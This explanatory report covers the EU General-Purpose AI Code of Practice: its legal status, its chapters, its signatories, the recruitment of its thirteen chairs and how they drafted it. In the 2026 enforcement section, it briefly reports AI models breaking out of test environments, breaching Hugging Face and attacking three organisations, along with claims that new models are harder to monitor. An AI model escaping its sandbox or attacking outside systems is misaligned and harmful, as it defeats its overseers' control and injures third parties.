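# Chairing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a policy route for researchers

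## What the Code of Practice is and what force it has

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary rules for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. It supplements the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. A company that follows the Code can use this as evidence that it meets the Act's duties for such models. The European Commission released the text on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, appointed the experts to chair the drafting groups without pay.

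Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A provider is a company or other body, based in the EU or elsewhere, that develops such a model and places it on the EU market.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

Article 53 of the Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to do so responsibly. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

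Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act currently presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

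Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much for a release. The rules for general-purpose models were a late addition. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had none, and the two legislators, the Council of member-state governments and the European Parliament, each drafted additions in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither proposed a code of practice. That idea emerged only in the closed negotiations over the final text, apparently from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy objected to untested norms for these models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

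EU product law normally relies on harmonised standards to spell out how companies can meet a general duty. European standardisation bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not asked for one. Article 56 therefore provided for codes of practice as a stopgap and set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no adequate code emerged, the Commission could impose common rules of its own, which gave providers good reason to take part.

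The chairs did not decide two matters that directly affect the Code. The Commission set out in separate guidelines which models and companies the rules cover. The AI Office wrote the template for the public summary of training content, although Article 56 had listed that summary among the topics for a code. The template binds every provider, including those that do not sign the Code.

### The three chapters

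The final Code has three chapters, described as "separately authored" on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, it contains twelve commitments. A commitment states a duty, and the measures under it set out how a provider fulfils that duty.

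| Chapter | Part of the AI Act | Providers concerned | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53, documentation | All providers of general-purpose models | 1 |
| Copyright | Article 53, copyright policy | All providers of general-purpose models | 1 |
| Safety and Security | Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | 10 |

The Transparency chapter consists mostly of a standard Model Documentation Form, where providers record in one place the information that the AI Office, national authorities and downstream companies may need. The Copyright chapter covers providers' conduct. For example, their web crawlers should respect rightsholders' opt-outs from AI training, and rightsholders should have someone to contact with a complaint.

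Safety and Security is by far the longest chapter and applies to the fewest companies. Its signatories must examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. According to Digital Policy Alert, they must test for these risks with methods such as simulations and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and use the results to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before placing a model on the market, a provider must set out its assessment and safeguards in a Model Report and keep the report up to date. The law firm Jones Day (2025) notes that security controls must also protect the model from theft and unauthorised release throughout its life.

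The chairs had to add the most detail in this chapter. Article 55(1) lists the duties in four short points, while the corresponding part of the Code's March 2025 draft ran to sixty-one pages.

### From publication to legal effect

The Code was published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline. It needed two further steps to gain legal force, and the chairs controlled neither.

In the adequacy assessment, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, found on 1 August 2025 that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The obligations began to apply to newly released models the next day, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

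The other step was for providers to sign the Code, which the AI Office had invited them to do on 17 July. A provider joins by submitting a form signed by a senior executive, and it can join or leave at any time. The main benefit is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also count a provider's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

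Faithful adherence to the Code is evidence that a provider complies with the law, and the Commission can weigh it against other evidence in the particular case. Neither signing the Code nor adhering to it proves compliance, so in this respect the Code is weaker than a harmonised standard. It also creates no new duties, since the Commission describes it as guidance on obligations that providers already have under the Act.

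For a time it was unclear which official act gave a code even this limited effect, because the original Article 56 contained two procedures. Besides the adequacy assessment, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure that gave the code "general validity within the Union". The European Parliament and Council removed the second procedure in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Their reason, given in recital 41, was that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Providers may rely on any code that has passed the adequacy assessment. The Commission now makes that assessment itself and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

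The amendment thus confirmed the Code's existing status and ruled out a stronger one. The same law postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or later. But the provisions on general-purpose models, including the duties of model providers, "continue to apply as planned", the National Law Review reported.

### What a provider must show without signing

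A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and demonstrate this by "other adequate means". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the provider reports its measures to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models for testing, because the AI Office knows less about how the provider works.

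The gap analysis is important for judging the chairs' job because a company that rejects the Code may well end up comparing its own practice with it, line by line. The Commission offers this only as an example, and a provider could build its case differently, but no other official text is as detailed. The chairs were in effect writing the reference point for the whole industry, including the companies that disliked the result.

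That reference point could also last for some time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can facilitate updates, but it has to invite signatories to sign any new version. In the meantime, it chairs a Signatory Taskforce, in which the companies work towards applying the existing text consistently.

### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first signatories the Commission named on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as smaller European developers such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

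Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The Act expressly provides for a partial signature only in the reverse case, where a provider without systemic-risk models limits itself to the duties in Article 53. The Commission still accepted xAI's choice. In practice, a provider can now choose which of the three chapters to sign, but it loses the benefits of those it leaves out.

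The European Commission's list had 28 companies besides xAI in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight companies were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The Commission gave no reason. The eight were little-known firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and every large developer stayed on the list. Meta was still absent, as were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers. Coverage is therefore good among frontier American companies other than Meta, and weaker among developers that release their models for anyone to download.

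### Enforcement in 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. It promised to treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate providers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes them from the perspective of a lawyer who represents providers. The Office expected companies to have signed the Code by then or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, and it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen,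 the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this remark new in connection with actual incidents.

Regnier was answering a question about incidents involving AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that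 the questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole Code. Under the Commission's stated policy, officials should first examine whether the companies adhere to it, and the questions on risk assessment and security fall within its Safety and Security chapter. It is less certain how much officials can establish. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other civil-society groups warned that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

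In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research activities and both breaches happened during tests. Lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the episodes could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, so the chairs' text can help the Commission here only if Article 55 applies.

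## How the chairs were recruited and chosen

The European AI Office opened its search on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, with a *Call for Expression of Interest* that invited companies, civil-society groups, academics and other experts to help draft the Code. The Office did not advertise the post of chair separately, and individuals could use the same online form to apply to lead a working group. Applications closed on 25 August, so candidates had less than four weeks, during the European summer holidays, to send a CV and declare any direct or indirect interests connected with the Code.

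Only academics and other independent experts could apply to chair. Companies and associations joining the drafting had to show existing or planned operations in the EU, but the AI Office set no such condition for individual experts. This affected who was chosen, since many researchers who work on the risks of advanced models are based in Britain or North America.

### Criteria and terms

The AI Office published three selection criteria. The first was expertise in the subject of at least one working group, because the chairs would have to condense highly technical comments from participants. Candidates could show this expertise with publications, academic qualifications or positions, research projects, awards or professional experience. The call required neither a doctorate nor a minimum number of years in the field.

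Candidates also had to show that they could do the job. The AI Office looked for experience of similar processes, such as moderating large discussions, drawing together comments from groups with different interests, and monitoring progress and reporting on it regularly. Under the same criterion, candidates had to be available for weekly work and for intensive periods between September 2024 and April 2025.

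The third criterion was independence. Chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to commit to acting in the public interest. The AI Office could publish appointees' CVs and declarations of interests. The call applied the independence requirement only to chairs, and critics later complained of conflicts of interest among the contractors who supported the chairs.

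The call gave no weights for the three criteria and described no interviews or selection panel. It also did not specify the number of vice-chairs. Candidates for chair and vice-chair came from the same pool, and the AI Office decided who would fill which role.

The post was unpaid. The AI Office offered logistical help from a contractor and planned to hold meetings online, so a chair could work from another continent. The Code appeared in July 2025 instead of April, so the job lasted longer than applicants could have expected. The chairs also had to sign a confidentiality declaration that the call had not mentioned.

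### From applications to appointments

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals responded to the call to take part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). The Commission did not say in the release how many of them had applied to chair, so it is hard to judge how competitive the selection was.

At the start of the process, the AI Office apparently gave participants a presentation with more detail on the applications and the selection. In December 2025 the researcher Mateus Carvalho requested a copy through AsktheEU, a website for obtaining documents from EU institutions. His request also covered participants' comments on the drafts, and the Commission proposed limiting it to fifteen documents. Carvalho replied that this was too few for meaningful research. The Commission later sent several batches of attachments,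 but the public correspondence does not show whether the presentation was among them.

Before the chairs were appointed, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer published an opinion piece on the choice, *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), and had worked on the AI Act negotiations. Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati. They called the chairs "de facto pen holders" and urged the AI Office to select them by merit, meaning expertise on general-purpose models combined with practical experience of running committees at European or international level.

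Zenner and Kutterer considered independence crucial to the Code's credibility. An earlier EU code, the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, had given many auditors the impression that companies committed to the minimum. The Commission then brought civil society into the process and pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. According to Zenner and Kutterer, the AI Office used that experience as a blueprint.

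On nationality, they advised strong EU representation, because the Code should reflect EU values. But they also wanted a significant number of internationally renowned experts, whose presence would make it easier for companies outside the EU to accept the Code.

Zenner and Kutterer expected the appointments in mid-September. On 24 September, with the first plenary less than a week away, the AI Office had still not announced any names. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process.

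By then three MEPs, Voss (centre-right), Svenja Hahn (liberal) and Kim van Sparrentak (Green), had sent the Commission a written question. They asked how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could deliver an adequate Code in the time available. The Commission had not replied when it announced the appointments on 30 September, according to Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn*, compiled from parliamentary records, lists a question on the appointment of the chairs under 5 December 2024, after the chairs had published their first draft. The list contains only questions, so it does not show whether the Commission eventually answered.

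The thirteen were announced on the day of the plenary, so they started work in public the same day the other participants learned who they were. They also took over a consultation that had closed twelve days earlier with almost 430 submissions.

### The thirteen appointees

The table follows the biographies in the Commission's announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. It shows each person's position at the time.

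| Working group | Name | Role | Affiliation | Career stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency | ELLIS Alicante Foundation, Spain | Director of a research foundation |
| | Alexander Peukert | Co-chair, copyright | Goethe University Frankfurt, Germany | Law professor |
| | Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | Stanford University, US | Research lead at a university centre |
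| | Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, copyright | University of Ottawa, Canada | Law professor |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Chair | Medical University of Vienna, Austria | Associate professor |
| | Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair | University of Oxford, UK | Postdoctoral researcher |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair | Independent | Systems designer, formerly at DeepMind |
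| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Université de Montréal and Mila, Canada | Professor, Turing Award winner |
| | Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair | KIRA Center, Germany | Founder and director of a policy non-profit |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair | University of Cambridge, UK | Doctoral candidate |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Chair | Stanford University, US | Policy fellow, former MEP |
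| | Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair | Center for a New American Security, US | Policy researcher, adjunct fellow |
| | Anka Reuel | Vice-chair | Stanford University, US | Doctoral candidate |

Working Group 1 had two co-chairs because it covered two subjects. Each of the other groups had one chair and two vice-chairs. The AI Office had planned for one chair to coordinate all four groups, but never filled that post.

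The chairs and vice-chairs ranged unusually widely in seniority for a body that writes rules for an industry. Bengio holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Schaake sat in the European Parliament for ten years. Two of the vice-chairs had not yet finished their doctorates, and a third had recently finished. Everyone who led or co-led a group had an established career.

The younger appointees' job titles can understate what they had done. Rajkumar had advised the British technology secretary and, in that role, co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Reuel's doctoral research on technical AI governance and Ziosi's postdoctoral work on standards for the most advanced models were close to the subjects of their working groups. Zenner and Kutterer had described AI safety as a "nascent and evolving research field", and few people have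 decades of directly relevant experience in such a field.

Several of the appointees had worked on the same earlier projects. Rajkumar and Zacherl had both been at the UK AI Safety Institute from its beginning, where Zacherl helped build the technical research team and the team that tested autonomous systems. Bengio chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an evidence review backed by 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Privitera was its lead writer, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel.

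These connections were closest in Working Group 3. One of Bengio's two vice-chairs had written the report with him, and the other, Rajkumar, had been a researcher at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. This does not show that contacts decided the appointments, because the report and the institute were among the few places to gain the experience the call asked for. But a researcher without a similar record would probably have found it harder to meet the second criterion.

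Nearly all the appointees were computer scientists or specialists in AI governance. The only two lawyers, Peukert and Castets-Renard, both worked on copyright. The nine people in the other three groups, none of them lawyers, had to turn the four short points of Article 55 into detailed rules. They could get legal advice from the AI Office, which gave the office more influence over the text.

The independence criterion evidently did not rule out people who had once worked for a provider, since Zacherl's biography mentions earlier research at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The call concerned candidates' current interests.

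### Geography and gender

When the Commission announced the result, it listed different criteria from those in the call. It kept expertise and independence, added geographical diversity and gender balance, and left out the ability to do the job. Applicants could have guessed the additions, since the EU usually considers both when it makes appointments, and Zenner and Kutterer had predicted them.

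Five of the thirteen people chosen were women, including two of the five chairs and co-chairs. The Commission listed a country beside each name, and for ten of the thirteen it was an EU member state. The exceptions were Bengio and Rajkumar, both listed under Canada, and Bommasani, an American. But eight of the thirteen were based at institutions outside the EU, including three at Stanford. Five of those eight were Europeans working abroad.

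The AI Office thus followed both parts of Zenner and Kutterer's advice on nationality, largely by appointing Europeans who had moved abroad. The balance among EU countries was weaker. Four of the ten had German nationality, counting Privitera, who is also Italian, and none came from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later.

The appointments matched the call for committee experience less closely. Some appointees had a great deal of it. Schaake also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, Peukert had chaired the European Copyright Society, and Anderljung belonged to an OECD expert group on the future of AI. Castets-Renard had served in the expert group for the Commission's Observatory on the Online Platform Economy, according to the University of Ottawa's *A new era of AI governance*. But the biographies of five appointees, including all three leaders of Working Group 2, mention no comparable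 work. The published biographies are short, and the applications may well have contained more. Still, the AI Office seems to have accepted subject expertise as the main qualification for some posts.

### Similar roles since 2024

The AI Office used the same method a year later. On 4 September 2025 it opened a call for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which covers the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office would again appoint the chairs and vice-chairs, who would write the first draft using the results of a public consultation. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* confirms that they had to be independent experts, as in 2024. It gives the application deadline as 2 October, while the Commission's notice gives 9 October,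 so the AI Office apparently extended it by a week.

This time there were six posts across two working groups. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lists a chair and two vice-chairs for each group on its title page. The AI Office matched their backgrounds to the subject more closely than it had for the first Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice*, reported that people with a technical background would lead the group on labelling technology, and specialists in media studies and law would lead the group on deepfakes. Anja Bechmann, who chaired the deepfakes group, is a professor of media studies at Aarhus University in Denmark. One of her vice-chairs, Giovanni De Gregorio, is a law professor in Lisbon.

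The workload was again heavy. The University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* describes eight months of work, with dozens of meetings, workshops and bilateral discussions. The experts finished on 10 June 2026, within the ten months the AI Office had announced. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

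More places opened on the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models. Its conditions were stricter than those for the chairs in 2024. The European Commission required members to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to be independent of any AI provider. It also reserved 80% of the places for experts from the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland. Going by the countries listed beside their names, 77% of the thirteen chairs came from these states, just short of that quota. The two doctoral candidates among the chairs would have had to argue that their experience was equivalent to a doctorate.

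| Role | Applications closed | Places | Announced duration | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs of the general-purpose AI Code | 25 August 2024 | 13 | September 2024 to April 2025 | Draft the Code |
| Chairs of the code on AI-generated content | 9 October 2025 | 6 | About 10 months | Draft the code |
| Scientific Panel | 14 September 2025 | 60 | 24 months, renewable | Advise on models and risks |

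Panel members help assess the risks of particular models, advise on how to evaluate them, and alert the AI Office to emerging risks, according to the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). They therefore have a role in enforcement, which the chairs of the Code never had, but they do not write the rules that providers sign. The panel also has a firmer legal basis. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for it, whereas the Act mentions independent experts only among the stakeholders who may support the drafting of a code. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

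By contrast, members of the Advisory Forum, another body under the Act, elected two co-chairs in November 2026 to lead it for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One is from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and represents the forum's non-commercial members. The other is from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata and represents the commercial members.

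Researchers can also help apply the existing Code without taking on a long appointment. In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications of the outside organisations that evaluate models under the Code, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). This topic affects who may check a provider's safety claims, an area where critics consider the present system weak. The AI Office has also sought experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

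The next opportunity to change the Code itself should come with its first regular review, due by about the summer of 2027. In September 2026, the European Commission's page about the Code listed no call for new chairs. The Commission has recruited independent chairs for two codes in a row, so a third call is plausible. But the Act does not require the AI Office to appoint chairs for a revision, and the Office could prepare a limited update with the companies in the Signatory Taskforce.

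## What the chairs did and how far their power went

The chairs wrote three drafts of the Code and a final text between October 2024 and July 2025, collecting comments from participants and providers before each version. The AI Office had planned this cycle before it appointed them. It planned three rounds, and at first it was unclear whether participants could comment again after the third draft. They could, so four rounds of written and oral feedback went into the final Code.

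### One drafting round

The chairs started the first draft from the AI Office's public consultation, which had drawn 427 submissions on transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and the later review of the Code. They also held a workshop with providers and looked at international texts such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) came out on 14 November, about six weeks after the opening plenary. It had 36 pages, 22 measures and many boxes with open questions for participants. The chairs called it "light in detail", partly because they had lacked time to work out detailed proposals.

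The round that led to the second draft is the best documented. The working groups met online in the week of 18 November. Participants could speak, question the chairs and answer the chairs' polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The plenary then heard a summary, but only a few of its nearly 1,000 participants could speak. Providers met the chairs in separate workshops, an arrangement that critics attacked, and the Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants.

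The deadline for written comments was noon on 28 November, two weeks after the draft appeared, and the chairs received 354 submissions. They also had to explain their work to an EU steering group of national experts on 27 November, the AI Board on 10 December and a working group of the European Parliament the next day.

The second draft came out on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline for comments. Reading every submission in that time would have meant reading about 17 a day, including weekends. The text grew from 36 to 66 pages, and the chairs restructured it into commitments, measures and some sample "key performance indicators", which a company could use to show that it had carried out a measure.

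In their opening statement, the chairs said that because time was short, they had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding essential details and adjusting the burden to the size of the risk and of the company. They might still remove suggestions they had adopted, and they might have left a passage unchanged only because they had not reached it yet. Participants therefore could not tell from the draft whether the chairs had rejected a comment or had not yet considered it.

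The next deadline for comments was 15 January 2025, after the Christmas holidays. The working groups on governance and copyright were due to meet on 16 and 17 January, so their members had to send written comments before they could discuss the draft with the chairs. The chairs received 336 submissions this time. They had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March.

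| Version | Published | Written input before it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 427 consultation submissions | 22 measures, 36 pages |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 submissions | Commitments, measures and sample indicators, 66 pages |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 336 submissions | 18 commitments in four documents |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Comments until 30 March | 12 commitments in three chapters |

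In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the chairs dropped the performance indicators and told participants not to expect them in the final version. To make the text easier to follow, the chairs and vice-chairs also wrote two FAQs and an explainer, which appeared with the full text on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (2025).

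The last round took four months, compared with five weeks between the first and second drafts. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Outsiders could see less of this stage because no further draft appeared before the final text. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. The chairs finished the Code on 10 July, more than two months late.

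### What the chairs could decide

The chairs wrote the drafts and the final version of the code. Alexander Peukert, the co-chair for copyright, describes this as their most important task, ahead of moderating discussions and summarising comments. They presented all three drafts in their own names, and their names are on the front pages of the final chapters. They could also meet separately with any stakeholder who asked.

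Peukert writes that the chairs were in principle free to adopt rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected, and that they did so. In the European standardisation bodies, by contrast, the person who leads a working group also prepares drafts but has to secure consensus. Under the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the companies concerned or their associations write the codes of conduct. They may hire consultants, but they keep control of the text. Peukert knows of no other EU instrument below the level of legislation whose drafting the Commission handed to independent experts in this way.

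The AI Act gives independent experts only a supporting role, and it gave the chairs no such authority. Their power therefore depended on how the AI Office had organised the work, and the Office could organise the next code differently.

Peukert adds that the chairs sometimes drafted text the Commission did not welcome. He has an obvious interest in showing that the chairs were independent, but the second draft gives his claim some support. The AI Office added an information box to that draft, which pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and said the chairs' considerations on the subject "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines". The chairs still kept a list of systemic risks in the third draft and the final Code.

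### Where their power ended

The AI Office controlled most of the process around the text. It wrote the consultation questions, set the sequence of drafts and meetings, and published each version. It also worked with the chairs throughout to keep the text consistent and gave them legal advice, sometimes with the Commission's copyright unit.

The Office also kept control of the template for the public summary of training data. It presented its preliminary ideas to the participants once and let them comment in writing.

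The chairs had more difficulty with the question of which companies the rules would cover. They wrote the first draft on the assumption that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk, and warned that later drafts might have to change significantly if this proved wrong. In July 2025 the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for safety raised the issue again in a joint statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. But the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models. The Commission published its guidelines on scope eight days after the Code, so the chairs had to decide how strict the rules should be before they had official guidance on which companies would face them.

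Providers could refuse to sign, and the AI Office and the AI Board could find the text inadequate. The Commission kept its decision on adequacy open. When MEPs protested in March 2025 about how the third draft treated risks such as discrimination, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the Commission "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft".

Signing and approval took only about three weeks, from which Peukert concludes that the final text already reflected the positions and red lines of all the key actors. The speed suggests that the main negotiations had taken place before publication, although Meta's refusal to sign shows that the chairs had not satisfied every provider. The chairs did not need consensus, but their freedom to act without it had limits. They could overrule a civil-society group or a university, whose agreement the Code did not formally need, but overruling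 the large providers or the Commission could have left them with a code that nobody used.

Member states had less influence than the Act might suggest. The AI Board and its steering group on general-purpose models took shape only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun. Peukert describes the Board as largely an adviser or observer. National authorities had no influence because none was operating before the work ended. Article 56 gives the European Parliament no role, but the chairs consulted it in every round.

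### No coordinating chair

A coordinating chair was meant to keep the four groups' work coherent and consolidate their drafts, but the AI Office never appointed one. Peukert is certain that the vacancy contributed to the groups drifting apart.

The first draft of the Code was a single document with a common preamble. In December the chairs still intended to make all its parts fit together seamlessly, according to the European Commission. By March the text had split into four documents in noticeably different styles. The transparency section centred on a form for companies to fill in. Two law professors had written the copyright section in dense legal language. The safety section included drawings, a glossary and recommendations to the AI Office. The final Code was still divided this way, which later made it easier for the Commission to accept xAI's signature under only one chapter.

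A coordinator might not have prevented this. The AI Office had put transparency and copyright in one working group, although the Act treats them as separate duties with different exemptions. It had also divided the duties on systemic risk among three groups, although Article 55 sets them out together. The chairs corrected both groupings as they went along, and the three safety groups merged their work into one chapter without a coordinating chair. The final structure follows the Act more closely than the AI Office's original plan. But without a coordinating chair, nobody had the job of reading the whole Code as one text.

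### Confidentiality until 2030

All thirteen chairs signed a declaration that forbids them from disclosing details of the drafting process for five years after publication, until 10 July 2030. The AI Office can release them from this duty in writing.

Under this duty, chairs may still speak about the Code in general. Peukert has written about the process, drawing on public documents and his own experience, and other chairs have given interviews and published recommendations. But a chair may not freely disclose who proposed a particular rule or which company objected to it. The AI Office decides whether to allow exceptions, though its own influence is one of the main open questions. Researchers can try to obtain documents under the EU's access rules, as Mateus Carvalho did in December 2025, but this can reveal only what participants and officials put in writing.

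### How one rule changed

Measure 8.1 of the final Code covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Its history shows how the chairs turned a general principle into a rule, and the limits of their control over it.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered this in Measure 15, "Systemic risk ownership", which had two short parts. Companies would assign responsibility and resources for systemic risk at executive level, and for its oversight at board level, for instance by setting up a risk committee. Below the measure, the chairs asked participants whether the rule should depend on company size and whether it needed more examples of what would count as compliance.

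The final version deals with both. It divides the task into four responsibilities, which a company must define and distribute across its organisation as suits its structure. The chairs then described one arrangement that counts as compliance, provided it is appropriate to the risks of the company's models:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body such as a council |
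| Ownership | Executives in charge of activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A suitable party such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board or an independent body |

The executive who monitors the risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. Under the first draft, a head of research could have held all the executive responsibility for risk and in effect supervised their own work. Smaller companies can follow a simpler version, in which a single board member may handle oversight.

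The separation is strict only for companies that choose this arrangement. Others may divide the four responsibilities differently if they can justify it. The chairs gave companies a concrete model to copy without requiring them to use it, which probably made the rule easier for companies to sign up to, but also harder to enforce.

Officials and signatories have since taken over interpreting the Code. The Signatory Taskforce discussed the safety and copyright measures at its fourth meeting in July 2026 (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026). On 28 October, the European Commission department that includes the AI Office published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report covers all three measures on responsibility, resources and risk culture but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need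 for clarification is greatest". It interprets the measures as a lawyer would interpret a statute, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considering the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The Commission saw a need for such a report fifteen months after publication, which suggests that the chairs left important points open. Companies may now rely on the checklist more than on the measure itself.

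### The chairs' own accounts

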